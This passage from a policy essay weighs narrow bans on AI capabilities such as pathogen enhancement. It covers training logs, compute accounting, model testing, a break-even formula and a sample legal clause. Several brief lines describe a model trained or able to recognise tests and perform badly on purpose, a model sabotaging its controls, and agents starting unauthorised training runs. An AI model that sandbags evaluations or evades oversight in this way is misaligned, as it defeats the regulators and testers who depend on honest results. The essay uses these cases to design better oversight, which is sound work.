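Special hardware could help check larger training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with secure add-ons that could produce verifiable records of a run, including whether it used particular types of data. These records would not cover training in data centres that lack the hardware.

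#### Training logs

Logs are the best evidence under a reward test because they can show which tasks the model attempted and how graders scored them. But a company could omit forbidden tasks from its logs. To check, an inspector might take a saved copy of the model, repeat the next part of training with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the company's next saved copy.

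That requires a data centre that both sides trust with the company's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Researchers also need better ways to detect data and code designed to fool the check. Even accurate logs may be ambiguous. A reward for predicting how a virus will evolve could be part of a vaccine project or the first step in making the virus more dangerous.

#### Computing power

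An inspector can look for undeclared training runs by accounting for all of a data centre's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not done a large run. The developer would verify every declared job and show that none contributed to the forbidden run and that together they used the data centre's whole capacity.

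With 10,000 chips, the company has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 99% of them, 72,000 remain unverified. That is far too few for a pretraining run that uses thousands of chips for months. But the largest protein model in the filtering experiments regained its viral capabilities in at most 20 hours on one chip, so the unverified time would be enough for 3,600 runs of that size.

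*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Its methods could therefore support a ban on very large models much better than a ban on a narrow capability, which a developer might need little computing power to add to an existing model.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. The group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but combining many such groups for a large training run would be inefficient. The restriction wouldn't prevent fine-tuning that fits within one group.

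A determined government could also evade electricity monitoring by disguising training as other work. Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

#### Tests of the finished model

Only testing the model examines the capability directly, but the inspector must first know that the company has supplied the right model. Some existing chips have secure areas that could help by running only code both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The inspector could then confirm that the tested weights match the weights in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

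A test can't find a model that the company has hidden, and the company could train a model to do badly on the test. If the ban depends on the purpose of the training or on what the training rewarded, a high score doesn't prove a breach.

#### Missile silos and staff

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Silos are large, fixed and built for one purpose, whereas AI chips and electricity have many ordinary uses. Anthropic also wrote that the incentive to cheat would be enormous, because whoever secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. It considered verifying that everyone is complying harder than detecting a violation, and was pessimistic even about detection.

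The comparison is fair for determining what a data centre is doing, but less so for locating the large ones. Barnett notes that a relatively small number of data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors could probably find them, at least for now. They would struggle to establish the purpose of each run, and a ban on one capability depends mostly on that purpose.

People inside the company may therefore be the best source of evidence. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, as well as secure chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that record power use. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have good precedents. They work less well if only a few loyal employees know about the breach, and a small fine-tuning run might involve only a few people.

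Defenders of a ban can answer that a law doesn't need perfect detection. Most proposals for verification are meant to withstand hostile governments, but a domestic regulator can demand documents, question staff under oath and punish anyone who destroys records. These powers should work reasonably well against a large company, where many people would have to keep quiet, but poorly against a small group working abroad with a downloaded model. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

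### Banning a capability while others continue

Some British lawmakers want the UK to ban superintelligence whether or not other countries do. One told colleagues that such a system would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Out-Law News. A national ban would remove that danger, but it wouldn't stop a foreign system from attacking over the internet or a pathogen from crossing a border.

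Anthropic argues against halting alone, partly on the grounds that a pause by one developer would not create the wider public deliberation the company wants. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks that China is unlikely to join a pause and that nobody could enforce one without controlling the chip supply chain. Barnett wants restraint but agrees that it must be global.

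These objections are weaker against a narrow ban, because it reduces a developer's lead much less. Developers may also compete less over the capability itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, as they did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA technologies, but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

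On that reasoning, a ban on training models to enhance pathogens has better prospects than most, because almost nobody makes money from pathogen enhancement. A ban on training models to automate AI research has some of the worst prospects, because the leading companies are all competing to build such models. A government weapons programme might still secretly train a model to enhance pathogens, but it would probably already have expert staff, so the model would add less danger there than in the hands of a novice.

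### When a ban pays

A rough break-even test combines several of these claims. A ban pays if

p × H × f > B

where p is the yearly chance that the capability escapes its safeguards at any developer, H is the harm if it does, f is the share of that harm the ban averts, and B is the legitimate value lost each year. B should include the cost of compliance and any useful abilities that a developer has to give up along with the forbidden one.

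As an invented example, suppose p is 2%, H is $100 billion and f is 0.3. The expected harm is then $2 billion a year, and the ban averts $0.6 billion of it. The ban is worth it if it costs vaccine researchers and everyone else $0.4 billion a year, but at $5 billion even a perfect ban would not be, because the total expected harm is $2 billion.

A new rival outside the ban doesn't necessarily make the ban less worthwhile, because it increases the total risk even as it reduces the share of the harm that the ban averts. The table starts with developers under the ban that together contribute a 0.6% yearly risk, then adds rivals that the ban doesn't cover. All the figures are invented, and the totals are approximate because they simply add the small risks together.

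| Situation | p | f | Harm averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival trains the capability | 0.6% | 1 | $0.6 billion |
| Rivals add a separate risk of 1.4% | 2% | 0.3 | $0.6 billion |
| Many rivals add a separate risk of 5.4% | 6% | 0.1 | $0.6 billion |
| Rivals add 1.4%, and two-thirds of the attackers the ban would stop succeed with a rival's model | 2% | 0.1 | $0.2 billion |
| A rival publishes a model with the capability | Almost 100% | About 0 | About $0 |

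If each developer might have its own accident, removing the capability from one developer reduces the risk by about the same amount however many rivals there are. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a weak objection as long as the others keep their models reasonably secure. It is stronger when attackers can switch to an easier target, and decisive when anyone can download an equivalent model. f could even be negative if the ban let a careless rival take the lead, though this is more likely with a general pause than with a narrow ban.

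The formula can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. If p is 0.2% instead of 2%, the averted harm in the first example falls to $60 million. H is just as uncertain. A pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 would cost trillions of dollars, and with a harm of $10 trillion, a yearly chance of 0.02% again gives an expected harm of $2 billion. H also has to include harm in later years, since a stolen model remains dangerous. The test is still useful for showing what people disagree about. Amodei's case for good safeguards, for example, is a claim that developers can make p small.

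### Four candidates for a ban

The same five claims can be used to compare capabilities. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Capability | More harm than good | Hard to contain | Possible to name and separate | Possible to detect a breach | Worth banning if others continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen enhancement | Yes, outside a few laboratories | Yes, since one leak could be enough | Partly: filtering works on rare facts in small models | Partly: tests exist, but small runs are easy to hide | Yes, until someone publishes an equivalent model |
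| Software exploitation | No, because defenders need it | Partly: access limits help, and so does patching | No: easy to name, but tied to general coding skill | Partly: tests measure the skill well but not the purpose | Little, because rivals compete on coding |
| Automated AI research | Disputed | Yes, if the model might sabotage its controls | No: it consists mostly of coding and reasoning | Partly: large runs are visible, but internal use is not | Little, because rivals could pull ahead |
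| Generation of child sexual abuse material | Yes, with almost no legitimate use | Yes, once someone publishes a capable image model | Partly: purpose-built tools are clear, general models are not | Partly: police can seize tools, but testing needs legal permission | Yes, though offenders may switch tools |

A strong result in one column can't always make up for a weak one in another. If developers can't separate a capability from ordinary coding, a ban will also restrict much of ordinary coding, even if inspectors can measure the capability perfectly. Poor detection is less of a problem, because criminal laws deter some people even when the police catch only a minority of offenders. The British offence on image generators avoids the separation problem by covering only tools made or adapted for abuse.

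The argument for a ban is much stronger for pathogen enhancement and abuse images than for the other two capabilities. For automated AI research, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safeguards instead of a ban. It recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI takes over the work, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

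### A sample clause

A clause on pathogen enhancement might read as follows. The numbers are placeholders.

1. **Capability.** Practical help in making a pathogen with pandemic potential more transmissible, more lethal, or better able to evade immunity or treatment, beyond what a biology graduate could achieve with the tools publicly available on 1 January 2027.
2. **Forbidden act.** No one may reward a model for this capability during training, or train a model on material they have selected to teach it. If a model fails the test below, its developer must stop the run, secure the weights and notify the regulator within 72 hours. Within 30 days, the developer must delete the model and return to an earlier copy that passes.
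3. **Test.** Licensed testers switch off the model's safeguards. They may retrain a copy with up to $10,000 of computing power and reference data that the regulator supplies. The model fails if it exceeds the regulator's published score on harmless tasks that require the same skills.
4. **Exemptions.** Licensed testers may train the capability into an isolated copy, which they must delete afterwards. Licensed laboratories may train specialised models inside a secure research environment, but may not remove the weights.
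5. **Evidence.** Developers must keep signed records of their data, tasks, graders and saved models for five years, for every run above 100 chip-hours. Staff may report a suspected breach to the regulator in confidence.
6. **Review.** The clause expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. An independent panel of biologists and AI researchers must first publish its findings on whether the ban has reduced the risk and what legitimate research it has prevented.

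The retraining allowance serves a similar purpose to the phrase "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's summary, but it specifies how much modification counts. The review requires those who want to keep the rule to justify it. By contrast, the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence stays in place until the statement's conditions are met. The draft *international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) provides for review conferences and whistleblower protections.

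A determined developer could evade the clause in several places:

- The 20-hour retraining of the protein model falls below the 100 chip-hour limit for records. Lowering the limit to ten hours would catch it, but would also create paperwork for students who fine-tune small models.
- A company could sell a model that passes the test, then separately sell a collection of virology exercises and graders. The customer would do the forbidden training. Lawmakers would need to restrict that material too, without making it illegal to publish ordinary virology.
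- A developer could divide the capability between two models, one that proposes mutations and another that plans the experiments. Each might pass on its own, so the testers would need to examine models and search tools in the combinations that customers are likely to use.
- A model could recognise the published type of test and perform badly. Secret tasks would make this harder, but would also leave an honest developer less sure of whether its model complies.
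- A developer could keep a hidden copy after claiming to have deleted the model. As Barnett points out, no inspector could prove otherwise.
- A company could do the training in another country and sell access to the model over the internet. The clause would need to cover imported services as well, and even then it wouldn't stop someone from downloading the weights.
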